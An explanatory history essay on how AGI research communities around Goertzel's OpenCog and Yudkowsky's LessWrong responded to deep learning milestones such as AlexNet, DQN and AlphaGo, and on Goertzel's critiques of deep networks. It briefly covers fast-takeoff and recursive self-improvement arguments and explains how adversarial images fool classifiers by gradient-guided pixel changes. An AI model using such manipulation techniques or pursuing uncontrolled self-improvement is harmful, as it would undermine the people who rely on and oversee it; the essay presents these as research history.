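# How the older AGI communities received deep learning, 2012 to 2016

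## The older AGI communities and the deep learning results they faced

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. For decades few researchers worked on it directly. Most of the field built what Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called "narrow AI", programs for one specialised job such as playing chess or proving theorems. Around 2012 the people who wanted to build a general mind kept in touch through a few mailing lists, a small annual conference and a few long-running software projects. Over the next four years deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on data so that they find useful features themselves, gave AI its most visible successes in a long time. Two of the biggest came from DeepMind, a London company whose founders already had ties to these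 communities.

### Who the communities were

The label "AGI" dates from about 2002, when Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI entrepreneur, was putting together a book on what he privately called "real AI". He thought that title too provocative and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel told this story in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, and added that he later found Mark Gubrud had used the phrase earlier, in passing. He said a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. Investors did not fund them, so he and Bruce Klein, a futurist chiefly interested in human immortality, set out to raise the profile of the whole subject first. They held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and paid for it themselves, with Klein paying the larger share.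 The first full conference was at the University of Memphis in 2008, and there has been one every year since.

Pei Wang of Temple University started a journal in 2009. In his online introduction to the subject, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he writes that AGI researchers set up their own venues because mainstream AI did not accept their outlook.

The venues were small. Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of that year's conference, report 103 submissions, from which they accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom hosted the 2012 conference in Oxford and polled the delegates. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reports 111 participants, seven of whom came only for a companion event on the risks of AGI. Seventy-two delegates replied, making them the largest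 group among the poll's 170 respondents. They typically expected human-level machines sooner than the other respondents did, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out. So they were already disposed to think AGI was near before they had absorbed any of the deep learning results.

Between conferences, much of the discussion took place by email. On the AGI list, a public mailing list, Goertzel argued with many independent builders, each with their own design. SL4, a list of the early 2000s, focused on what superhuman AI would be like and what it might do to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SL4 and had also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2012 most of SL4's discussion had moved to LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky started in 2009. The announcement *Singularity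 Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010) mentions a LessWrong meetup with dozens of attendees at the previous year's Summit, the Singularity Institute's public conference.

The two camps, AGI builders and Yudkowsky's readers, overlapped but disagreed about safety. Fridman (2020), in *Ben Goertzel*, introduces Goertzel as a former director of research at MIRI, and Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, places both SL4 and the Extropians, an older transhumanist circle, in the "early AGI enthusiast community". When Muehlhauser interviewed Pei Wang for LessWrong, one commenter objected that a new AGI would be nothing like a human child when it came to making it safe, and that Wang had assumed otherwise without any evidence. Someone replied that this objection summed up "the huge rift" between the site's view of AGI and more mainstream ones. Builders mostly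 thought people could raise and educate a young AGI, an assumption that Yudkowsky's readers mostly thought could get everyone killed.

Four projects come up again and again in what follows:

- **OpenCog** was Goertzel's open-source attempt at a whole mind, with links to his company Novamente. A web page titled *AGI*, a blunt catalogue of such systems, credits it with "many warts and serious architectural failings", and still rates it above every other system its writer knew.
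- **NARS**, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, was Wang's. It is a reasoning program for a situation in which knowledge and computing time always fall short, so every conclusion stays open to revision by later experience.
- **Soar** was the veteran. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it in the early 1980s, and Laird, by then at the University of Michigan, published a book-length account in 2012.
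- **Numenta** was a California company under Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, who wanted to copy the working principles of the human neocortex.

Some people on the AGI list were hobbyists who worked on their designs unpaid in their spare time, but "hobbyist" is a poor description of the conference. Google hosted the 2011 meeting at its headquarters, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave a keynote. Schmidhuber and colleagues list committee members from IBM, Honda's research institute, NASA and many universities, along with Stephen Reed of Texai. The local organising team included Rod Furlan, listed as an "Entrepreneur". Springer advertised the first AGI book, which Goertzel edited, as the work of people at universities, corporations and research institutes. Many of these people were AI professionals who worked on AGI as a sideline. Goertzel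 told Muehlhauser that the 2006 workshop brought out researchers who had kept their AGI ambitions secret because they feared for their reputations.

Money was short almost everywhere. In 2013 Goertzel, a leading AGI researcher, listed among his posts chief scientist of a financial prediction firm, chairman of two software companies and research professor in Xiamen, which gives some idea of how he earned a living. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) later counted 45 active projects in the world. This is probably an upper bound for 2012, because the count was made after the deep learning boom.

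### DeepMind as a partial offshoot

Besides naming this community's subject, Legg had worked at Webmind, Goertzel's dot-com company, from 1999 to 2001. He then did a doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

That August, Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The list *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) gives the title of Hassabis's talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Legg spoke on universal measures of intelligence and sat on a panel with Goertzel, Yudkowsky and the psychologist John Tooby. An article on the website of SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reports that Hassabis began a sentence in his talk about different approaches to building something,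 then stalled before saying "AGI". The term was apparently awkward to say aloud even at the summit. A year later Hassabis and Legg were on the programme committee of the 2011 AGI conference, both listed under the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute at University College London, with no mention of DeepMind.

These ties explain DeepMind's goal better than its methods. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trace their technique to a 1990s backgammon program, academic work on reinforcement learning and recent image-recognition networks, not to OpenCog, NARS or Soar. One small technical link was Alex Graves, a co-author of the Atari paper, who had also co-written "On Fast Deep Nets for AGI Vision" for the 2011 AGI conference. People at the conference had therefore encountered deep networks before the networks became famous. Goertzel also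 had a short paper in the conference proceedings on linking deep learning to symbolic reasoning.

The difference in resources soon became enormous. In early 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then a firm of about 60 people, for roughly $500 million.

### Three ideas the communities brought with them

*Symbol grounding* is the problem of how a system's internal symbols come to mean things in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named it in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries and never to the things the words refer to. A program that stores "cats are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" is in much the same position. It can derive that cats are warm-blooded, but the derivation would work just as well if one replaced CAT throughout with any other token. Harnad's remedy was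 to tie a base of elementary symbols to categories learned from the senses, and to build the remaining symbols out of those. Deep learning mattered to this debate because a deep network learns categories from raw images. It did not settle the debate. A network that correctly classifies cat pictures has a cat detector, but it is far from obvious that a detector amounts to a concept if the system cannot use it to reason or act.

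*Architecture-first design* is the view that AGI needs a planned arrangement of distinct parts, called a cognitive architecture, within which learning happens. In Soar, for example, a working memory holds facts about the current situation, and if-then rules fire when their conditions match those facts. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal to break the deadlock. If it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule so that it can avoid the same deadlock later. Soar therefore learns, but its designers decided in advance what kind of thing it can learn and where that is stored. Supporters of this approach argue that perception, memory and planning are different kinds of work, and that a single learning procedure would need infeasible amounts of data and computing to discover that division. The usual objection is that designers guess wrong, and the boundaries they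 draw between parts then limit what the system can learn. The two sides disagree about how much structure a system needs before training starts, and the Atari and Go programs were evidence on that question.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. A "hard" or fast takeoff lasts hours to months. The argument for it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be a better designer still, and the process would repeat. Progress accelerates if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but gradually stops if the remaining improvements get harder faster than the designer gets smarter. The speed also depends on whether the machine can improve itself by rewriting software alone or has to wait for new chips and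 slow experiments. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated these questions at length in 2008. Some in these circles were willing to say when they feared such events might happen. On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk in London to an audience of 50, and his last slide was headed "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario", as David Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

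### ImageNet, 2012

The first of the deep learning results was in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs had to assign each test picture to one of 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, which had an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

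A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Filters in the early layers come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. Training adjusts the filters and the network's other weights to reduce its errors on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Rival entries relied on features that experts had designed over many years, which is why a gap of eleven percentage points made such an impression. The result was notable for anyone interested in grounding because the network had learned useful visual categories from pixels and labels with so little human help.

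### DQN, 2013 and 2015

AlexNet was trained on pictures that each came with a correct answer, but an agent playing a game has only a score, which may arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with this situation, trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, combined reinforcement learning with a deep convolutional network to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s.

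The input is the last four frames of the screen, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The output is one number for each available joystick action, and the first seven games had between 4 and 18 actions. That number, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as it can from then on, with later rewards counting for less than early ones. To play, the agent picks the action with the highest number. During training it picks at random, at first on every move and later on one move in ten, so that it keeps trying different actions.

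Learning consists of making these estimates agree with one another. After each step the agent knows the reward $r$ that it just received and the new situation $s'$. The network's weights $\theta$ then change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\Big]\,\nabla_{\theta}\,Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The error, in square brackets, is a revised estimate minus the old one. The first two terms form the revised estimate, which is the reward just received plus the value of the best next action multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ gives the direction in which to move the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. The symbol $\theta^{-}$ is an older copy of the weights, held fixed for a while so that the revised estimate does not shift with every update. Suppose the network puts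 the value of moving left in Breakout at 3.5. The agent moves left and gains 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 3.0. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the revised estimate is 3.97, so the weights shift slightly to raise the old estimate. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the rewards they led to.

Earlier attempts to pair this kind of learning with neural networks were often unstable. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the agent's own behaviour determines what data it gets next, so an agent that currently prefers going left mostly sees the left side of the screen. DeepMind's remedy was experience replay, in which the program stores its experiences (up to a million recent frames in the 2013 version) and trains on random samples of them, mixing old behaviour with new. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to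 Actions*, write that performance fell severely when they switched replay off.

In the 2013 paper, DQN played seven games, beating all previous learning methods on six and a human expert on three. The version that made headlines appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. It covered 49 games, and DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 of them. DeepMind also rated DQN on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. According to *Nature DQN*, a set of notes on the paper, DQN reached at least 75% on 29 games. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall and send the ball up behind the bricks, a strategy whose benefit comes only after some setup.

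DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game and gave the program no information specific to any of them, which was the basis for calling it general. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network that had mastered Breakout had not been trained on Pong. People in the AGI communities tended to cite whichever fact supported their case.

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, jump a gap and dodge a skull to fetch a key before earning any points, and random joystick movements almost never complete that sequence. Without any reward, the error in the formula has nothing to pass back, so DQN doesn't learn. People find the game manageable because they know what keys and ladders are for, so it became the standard example for people who thought DQN lacked concepts. Later work overcame this failure. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes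 a 2020 system that succeeded on 57 Atari games, with an added controller that governed how it learned in each one.

### AlphaGo, 2016

Chess programs had succeeded by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions they led to, but this method had not worked for Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with about 250 and 150 for Go. It is also very hard to write a formula that tells who is ahead in a Go position. DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, used deep networks to deal with both the number of continuations and the difficulty of scoring positions.

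The *policy network* narrows the choice of moves by assigning a probability to each legal move. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's move, which it did 57.0% of the time. The best previous result was 44.4%. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations per move.

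The *value network* replaces the missing formula by predicting who will win from a given position. Training it on human games went badly at first. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome, so the network memorized games instead of learning to evaluate positions. DeepMind avoided this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

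AlphaGo uses the networks in a *tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each branching point, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of times it has been visited. The bonus steers the search first toward moves the policy network favors, then toward those it has visited less. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a quick playout by a cruder policy, and uses this score to update the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

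In the AlphaGo paper, the network trained to imitate human players worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained by self-play, presumably because humans consider a wider range of good moves. Averaging the value network's estimates with the results of quick playouts clearly worked better than using either alone. AlphaGo thus combined learned parts within a structure its designers had chosen, so both those who believed in planned architectures and those who believed in learning could find some support in it.

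AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0. Silver and colleagues remark that observers had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away. In Seoul in March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by 4 games to 1. DeepMind estimated from its own data that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the program's 37th move in the second game. Lee's only win, in the fourth game, depended on a move that was just as improbable. In its account of the match on Google's blog, DeepMind called the program one small step and wrote that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was "still a long way" off.

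## OpenCog's response to DeepMind

AlphaGo's mix of learned networks and hand-designed search resembled, in outline, what Ben Goertzel had been trying to build since the late 1990s. His Webmind system ran reasoning and pattern-finding programs as a swarm of agents. Its successor, Novamente, arranged similar programs around one central store of knowledge. In 2008 large parts of Novamente's code became the open-source project OpenCog, as Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) recount in *OpenCog Hyperon*. Goertzel commented on DeepMind's results as they came out, judging them against his own design.

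### How OpenCog works

OpenCog's central store is the *AtomSpace*, a network of nodes and links. One link can join many nodes or point to other links, so the AtomSpace can hold a fact, a statement about that fact and a small program in the same form. Links also carry numbers for how probable a statement is and how much evidence supports it.

A member of OpenCog's mailing list asked what an AI would make of a box with ten mice and a cat in it. Arithmetic gives eleven objects, but anyone who knows cats would expect the cat to attack the mice. Linas Vepstas (2016), one of OpenCog's main developers, replied in *What CYC has done wrong* that "cat" is just a single node in OpenCog. What the system knows about cats is in the links around that node: cats have claws, cats kill small animals, old fat cats are slow. To imagine the box, OpenCog would follow the links from "cat" and "mouse" until it concluded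 that a mouse may soon be dead. It would fail if a fact was missing or if there were too many paths to explore in the time available.

Several programs read and write this shared store. *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, or PLN, does the reasoning. Suppose 90% of cats hunt, and that half of hunting animals and a tenth of non-hunting animals eat mice. If being a cat makes no further difference, then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 46%, of cats eat mice. PLN chains together many such steps and tracks the uncertainty of the result. *MOSES* learns procedures by evolution. It represents a program as a tree, attaches a "knob" to each part that can change, and keeps the variants that score best. A third component, *Economic Attention Networks*, allocates computing time among nodes. OpenCog also includes a simulator for replaying events and a separate component for managing goals.

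None of these methods was unusual alone. Goertzel's bet was on *cognitive synergy*, the idea that they can rescue one another. Each method runs into a combinatorial explosion when it works by itself, because the number of possible inferences or programs grows much faster than any computer can check them. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, calls a process "stuck" when it sees no step that it is confident will bring the system closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. He conjectures that it will then often be cheaper to translate a problem, solve it elsewhere and translate the answer back:

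$$\text{cost}(A \to B) + \text{cost}(\text{solve in } B) + \text{cost}(B \to A) \;\ll\; \text{cost}(\text{solve in } A)$$

The two processes have to be similar enough that translating between them takes little computation, but different enough that they don't get stuck in the same places.

Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues (2015) tried this on real data in *Speculative Scientific Inference via Synergetic Combination of Probabilistic Logic and Evolutionary Pattern Recognition*. They gave MOSES measurements of gene activity from 50 people in their nineties and 50 middle-aged people, and it evolved a formula for telling the groups apart. Roughly, one part of the formula rated a person as more likely to be in their nineties if the genes SEMA7A and TJP2 were unusually active and ARMC10 was not. MOSES could take the analysis no further because it had no information about what the genes do.

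PLN did have such information from the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of gene functions. TJP2 takes part in programmed cell death, which OpenCog's stored knowledge already associated with long life. ARMC10 and SEMA7A help regulate growth, although PLN established this for SEMA7A only by going up three levels of the catalogue. PLN then generated the hypothesis that TJP2 in combination with growth-regulating genes tends to promote longevity. It assigned this hypothesis a probability below 0.1, which was still higher than for a random gene and category, and the team offered it as a hint for laboratory work.

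The example illustrates the idea well, but the result is fairly weak. The original formula requires one growth gene to be active and the other inactive, whereas the generalisation treats them alike. The team wrote that the two programs together generalise much better than either alone, but they supported this with one worked case and no benchmark. They also admitted that PLN had no effective way of choosing which rule to apply next. PLN is at the centre of the design, and without such a method it runs into the combinatorial explosion again.

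### Goertzel's verdicts and how they held up

In March 2014, soon after Google bought DeepMind, Goertzel asked on his blog what other AGI entrepreneurs could learn from the sale. He didn't think that either DeepMind or Vicarious, a vision start-up that had just raised $40 million, had a particularly good business model. He pointed instead to their working demonstrations. Each took on a challenge that somebody else had set, and anyone could see at a glance that only people had been able to do it before. This was good advice, and DeepMind took the same approach with Go. OpenCog had more trouble producing such a demonstration. Goertzel promised new demos for early 2016, but that August Vepstas described OpenCog's ability to learn from text as "very primitive and crude and broken-ish" and said the project had no public knowledge base.

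In the same post, Goertzel correctly predicted that the new money marked a lasting surge and not a bubble. He expected ordinary machine learning to master object recognition and driving without general intelligence, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. He was less sure about translation, where he suspected that Google's statistical methods had reached a limit. Google moved its translation service to deep networks in late 2016, and the quality rose sharply.

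He then named four tasks for which the statistical methods of the day were not much use: working as a bicycle messenger on a crowded New York street, writing a newspaper article about a newly developing situation, learning a new language from real-world experience, and picking out the most meaningful human events in a crowded room. He was right about all four in 2014, though some of these claims have held up better than others.

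- **The newspaper article** went first. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote short news stories that readers could barely tell from human ones, though it invented the facts. Language models that can search the web now write usable articles about events later than their training data, provided that somebody has already put the facts online. Finding witnesses and getting them to talk is a different job.
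- **Learning a language** has fallen in part. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book and a word list placed in its prompt. This was learning from text. Closer to what Goertzel meant, researchers at New York University trained a network that year on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, and it learned to match some everyday words to pictures. That is a long way short of speaking a language.
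- **The crowded room** is hard to score. Models that accept video can describe who is doing what and guess which exchange matters, but Goertzel never defined "meaningful".
- **The bicycle messenger** has held up best. A courier has to balance, squeeze between vehicles, find the right door and climb the stairs, and no company has publicly shown a robot doing the whole job.

Most of this progress came from deep learning. Goertzel had expected it to cover only certain aspects of the problem, but it covered far more than that, at least for writing.

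In February 2015, newspapers were calling DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, a first step towards true AI. Goertzel called it "good solid work in deep reinforcement learning" in *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*, but denied that it was a breakthrough. Simple video games are so constrained that a program can ignore most of what a real-world agent must attend to. DeepMind had not tuned DQN to any single game, but he pointed out that one can still tune a system to games of that type. A more convincing system would have to learn new *domains*, and he thought DeepMind would need to add a lot to its approach to build one.

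This was a fair description of DQN. DeepMind's next steps were also mostly new games. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, but it was trained separately for each. Language models do move between domains, but partly because they are trained on text from nearly all of them, so their breadth is not quite what Goertzel asked for. A better test is ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and must work out the goal and how things behave. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. These environments are still small and tidy, but a deep network can now handle tasks that nobody prepared it for, which is most of what Goertzel found missing.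 He could take some comfort from the gap between the two scores, since a simple form of working memory accounts for it.

By October 2015 people on the AGI list were excited about a talk by Demis Hassabis. Goertzel answered them in *Is Google Deep Mind Close to Achieving AGI?* (2015). DeepMind had brilliant people, he wrote, but neither it nor OpenCog had done anything to persuade an open-minded sceptic that it was 90% likely to be on the right path. Researchers were choosing between approaches by intuition as much as by evidence.

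The statement was unusually candid for the leader of a rival project, and nobody in 2015 had grounds for 90% confidence in any approach to AGI. But it was a bit generous to OpenCog to describe both projects as "not yet 90%". DeepMind had measured results on 49 games that other people had designed, and OpenCog had nothing comparable.

Goertzel gave two reasons for hoping that the first AGI would not be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. He considered reinforcement learning "a very limited paradigm", and he thought a system with explicit probabilistic logic was far more likely to be rational. DeepMind's AlphaProof is an awkward case for him. It was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The network found the arguments, and the explicit logic was in the external checker. In 2024,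 AlphaProof and a companion geometry program reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Goertzel also didn't want a large corporation to own the first AGI, and he hoped that 500 to 1,000 academics, professional developers and hobbyists working on open-source code could outpace DeepMind. This was his worst forecast. Less than three weeks later, Google released its own deep learning software, TensorFlow, for free. Thousands of outsiders contributed to open-source AI over the following years, but many of them worked on TensorFlow and Facebook's rival software, PyTorch. In 2023 Goertzel and his colleagues still listed enlarging their developer community as a task.

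Goertzel commented on AlphaGo in January 2016, two months before its match with Lee Sedol. He agreed with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had objected to the press calling AlphaGo a triumph for deep learning when it was really a hybrid. Goertzel considered OpenCog a richer hybrid and thought that dealing with the everyday world would require a system of that sort. He doubted that deep learning accounted for even half of human-like cognition, and guessed that its share was about 15%.

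Goertzel was right about AlphaGo. AlphaZero later dropped the human games and quick playouts but kept the tree search. Some later systems are even closer to his own ideas. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has a language model propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and breeds from the best, much as MOSES does with its knobs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. The evolutionary search keeps trying new variations, and the language model proposes better ones than blind mutation would, which is almost exactly what Goertzel meant by synergy.

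The 15% figure is much harder to defend. Nobody can strictly refute it, because he never explained what it was a percentage of. But in a present-day language model, one network parses sentences, recalls facts, draws inferences, writes programs and makes plans. OpenCog divided those jobs among half a dozen components. The search routines, tools and memory files around the network are comparatively small.

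### The "pathologies" paper

Goertzel's most technical criticism of deep learning was a paper for the 2015 AGI conference, *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today’s Deep Learning Algorithms?* It starts from two odd findings about networks that recognise images.

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had produced pictures that look like random noise to a person but that a network placed in a familiar category with at least 99.6% confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had altered correctly classified photographs so slightly that people could not see the change, and the network then classified all of them as ostriches. These alterations work because a network is a smooth mathematical function, so a researcher can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter raises or lowers the score for "ostrich". The researcher then adjusts all the pixels at once in the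 direction that raises the score. Each adjustment has little effect, but the effects of tens of thousands of them add up.

Goertzel accepted that neither finding much affected practical accuracy, since few random pictures fool a network and most small alterations do no harm. He was more interested in the cause. He argued that a person who recognises a dog picks out its eyes, ears, nose and fur, while the networks had found clever combinations of visual features that separate one category from another without breaking the animal down into parts. In his view, they had overfitted to the *problem* rather than the data, because they were trained to sort pictures accurately and learned nothing more useful than that. He suspected "a theorem lurking here", namely that these errors occur if and only if a network fails to learn the high-level features that people commonly recognise.

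This would be a serious defect for an architecture like OpenCog, because a logic engine can reason with features such as "has fur" and "has four legs" but can do very little with an unnamed statistical blend that happens to correlate with dogs. Goertzel's central claim was that the flaw that makes the networks easy to fool would also make them hard to connect to the rest of a mind. He also objected that such networks resemble at best the parts of the brain that handle sight and hearing. Memory for the events of one's own life has its own circuitry, and he expected a brain-like AGI to need dozens to hundreds of specialised subsystems. Deep learning researchers had told him that this kind of memory would emerge from enough perceptual experience. He doubted it, but conceded that it was hard to prove them wrong.

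Goertzel's remedy was an *image grammar*, a set of rules for building pictures from parts, as an ordinary grammar builds sentences from phrases. For example, a face has two eyes above a nose, and an eye has a pupil inside an iris. He proposed that a network would avoid both faults only if one could read such a breakdown from the activity of its layers. To test this, he suggested generating a large set of pictures from a known grammar, training an ordinary network on them and checking that the faults appear. The next step would be to modify the learning method until the grammar became visible inside the network, then try the same method on natural photographs. He acknowledged that he had neither run the experiment nor proved the theorem.

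The computer scientist Leslie Smith replied to the paper. Deep learning researchers were meanwhile arguing over the same two findings. Zachary Lipton, in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, pointed out that the weakness affects nearly all machine learning algorithms. This makes the fault look less peculiar to deep networks, but it doesn't refute Goertzel, because simpler classifiers don't learn parts either. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, called the altered images "a recalcitrant problem" and thought that work on them might give algorithms a more accurate understanding of their tasks, which is close to what Goertzel hoped.

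Later research supports the first half of his diagnosis. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) calls the same thing "false structures", patterns that correlate with whiskers and paws but are simpler, easier to learn and unstable. Clune, who had helped make the original nonsense images, co-wrote *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025), which challenges the assumption that better performance must mean better internal representations.

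The proposed theorem has held up less well. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI examined a well-known image network and found units that respond to eyes, dog heads and wheels, and a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below. The network learned this small piece of image grammar through ordinary training, yet that kind of network is as easy to fool as any other. So a network can learn recognisable parts and still be brittle, presumably because it also keeps using the unstable patterns. The most successful defence so far is blunter than Goertzel's. It generates altered images during training and teaches the network the correct answers for them, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

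### DeSTIN and other attempts to add deep networks

Goertzel had wanted a deep network inside OpenCog before deep learning was famous. He chose DeSTIN, the Deep SpatioTemporal Inference Network, which *DeSTIN* presents as a combination of unsupervised learning and Bayesian inference. It is a stack of nearly identical units. Each unit at the bottom receives a small patch of the image, and those above cover larger areas. Each unit learns without labels to sort its input into recurring patterns, and passes a probability for each pattern upward. This suited OpenCog well because PLN already worked with probabilities. OpenCog could also, in principle, send its expectations back down, so that a system that had just heard a bark would recognize a dog more readily.

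In February 2011, Goertzel (2011) estimated in *Integrating OpenCog and DeSTIN* that the integration would take about two person-years. The work went slowly. The following year's conference paper, *Perception Processing for General Intelligence*, covered only greyscale vision and presented an initial design that was just starting to be implemented. That summer a student, Morrow (2012), set out in *DeSTIN/OpenCog integration* to build a framework for turning objects that DeSTIN had learned into OpenCog nodes. Two years later another student, Hu (2014), tested DeSTIN's output as a basis for classifying images. *Using DeSTIN and SVM or Neural Nets to Effectively Classify Images* concluded that DeSTIN's features for natural objects were not good enough for further AI applications, though preprocessing and careful tuning improved them.

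Goertzel's group got its best result, a modest one, by recording DeSTIN's internal states, searching them for frequent patterns and using those patterns as labels. Goertzel wrote in 2015 that the labels seemed to work like an image grammar in simple cases, but he could not say how general or robust the effect was. That year, OpenCog's overview of its components still described DeSTIN's contribution to a robot's senses in the future tense. In September 2016, four years after AlexNet, a volunteer in the thread *OpenCV for preliminary visual processing?* offered to connect OpenCog properly to a standard library of vision routines, because the existing link was too simple to be of much use.

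OpenCog's design made it difficult to borrow perception from the large laboratories. In May 2016 Google released SyntaxNet, a free program that uses a neural network to work out the grammar of English sentences. *Parsey McParseface and Google SyntaxNet* (Zucker, 2016) started a discussion of it on the OpenCog list. Goertzel welcomed SyntaxNet as a valuable resource that could nudge OpenCog's own language learning in the right direction. Vepstas liked it too, but complained that the reasoning layers had no way to send corrections back to the parser. Cognitive synergy requires components to exchange information in both directions, which finished components from outside usually do not allow, so pursuing it meant rebuilding much of what other people already had.

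Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov later connected OpenCog to Torch, a deep learning library. The combination ran, but OpenCog was far slower than the neural software, especially on graphics processors. The 2019 paper *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* adapted PLN to neural networks, rewriting it so that a network's training signal can pass through a chain of logical steps and adjust both the premises and the rules.

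### Hyperon and Goertzel's later position

Around 2020, OpenCog's developers decided to start again almost from scratch with a new system, OpenCog Hyperon, partly because the link to Torch was slow. Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and the theory of synergy, and adds a programming language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program is itself part of the AtomSpace, so the system can inspect, reason about and rewrite its own procedures, which it could not do with procedures in an ordinary language such as Python. Hyperon can also run across many independent computers through SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network for AI services that Goertzel leads. Since the 1990s, he has had the idea of preventing any central owner from controlling AGI.

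The rise of language models did not change the plan much. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human-level AGI would "defy achievement" by simple architectures, including language models and systems centred on them. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a paper on a possible core for Hyperon, still treats cooperation between different modules as the main road to AGI. But it gives neural ideas a larger role through *predictive coding*, in which each part of a network learns by correcting its own predictions instead of relying on one error signal sent back through all the layers.

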